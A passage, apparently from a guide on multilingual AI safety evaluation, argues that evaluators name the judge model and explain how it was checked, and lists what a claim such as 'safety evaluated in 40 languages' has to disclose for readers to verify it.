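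Evaluators should also name the judge and explain how people checked it. In the self-distillation study, one version of Llama had a failure rate of 6.4 percent when GPT-4o judged its answers and 1.4 percent when GPT-5.5 judged the same answers. Five people checked a sample of GPT-4o's labels and agreed with more than 97 percent of them, but they read English machine translations of the answers.

The company in the example could truthfully say that it had "evaluated safety in 40 languages", but readers would learn almost nothing from this. They can check a claim about coverage only if the evaluator states:

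- whether the claim is about the average, the worst language or the users of a product, and which languages it covers
- which of those languages had no full test, and why
- how each tested language got into the set, with the groups and their sizes for a random draw or the reason for a deliberate choice
- which languages were in the model's safety training, or that the developer didn't disclose this
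- the variety, script, number of prompts and number of runs for each language, who wrote or translated the prompts, and whether a native speaker checked them
- the shares of unsafe, refused and confused answers in each language, and the over-refusal rate on harmless prompts
- which judge graded the answers, and how often native speakers who read the original answers agreed with it
- how much weight each language has in any average, and the margin of error
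- the model version, the date of the test, and whether the prompts and the choice of languages were already public
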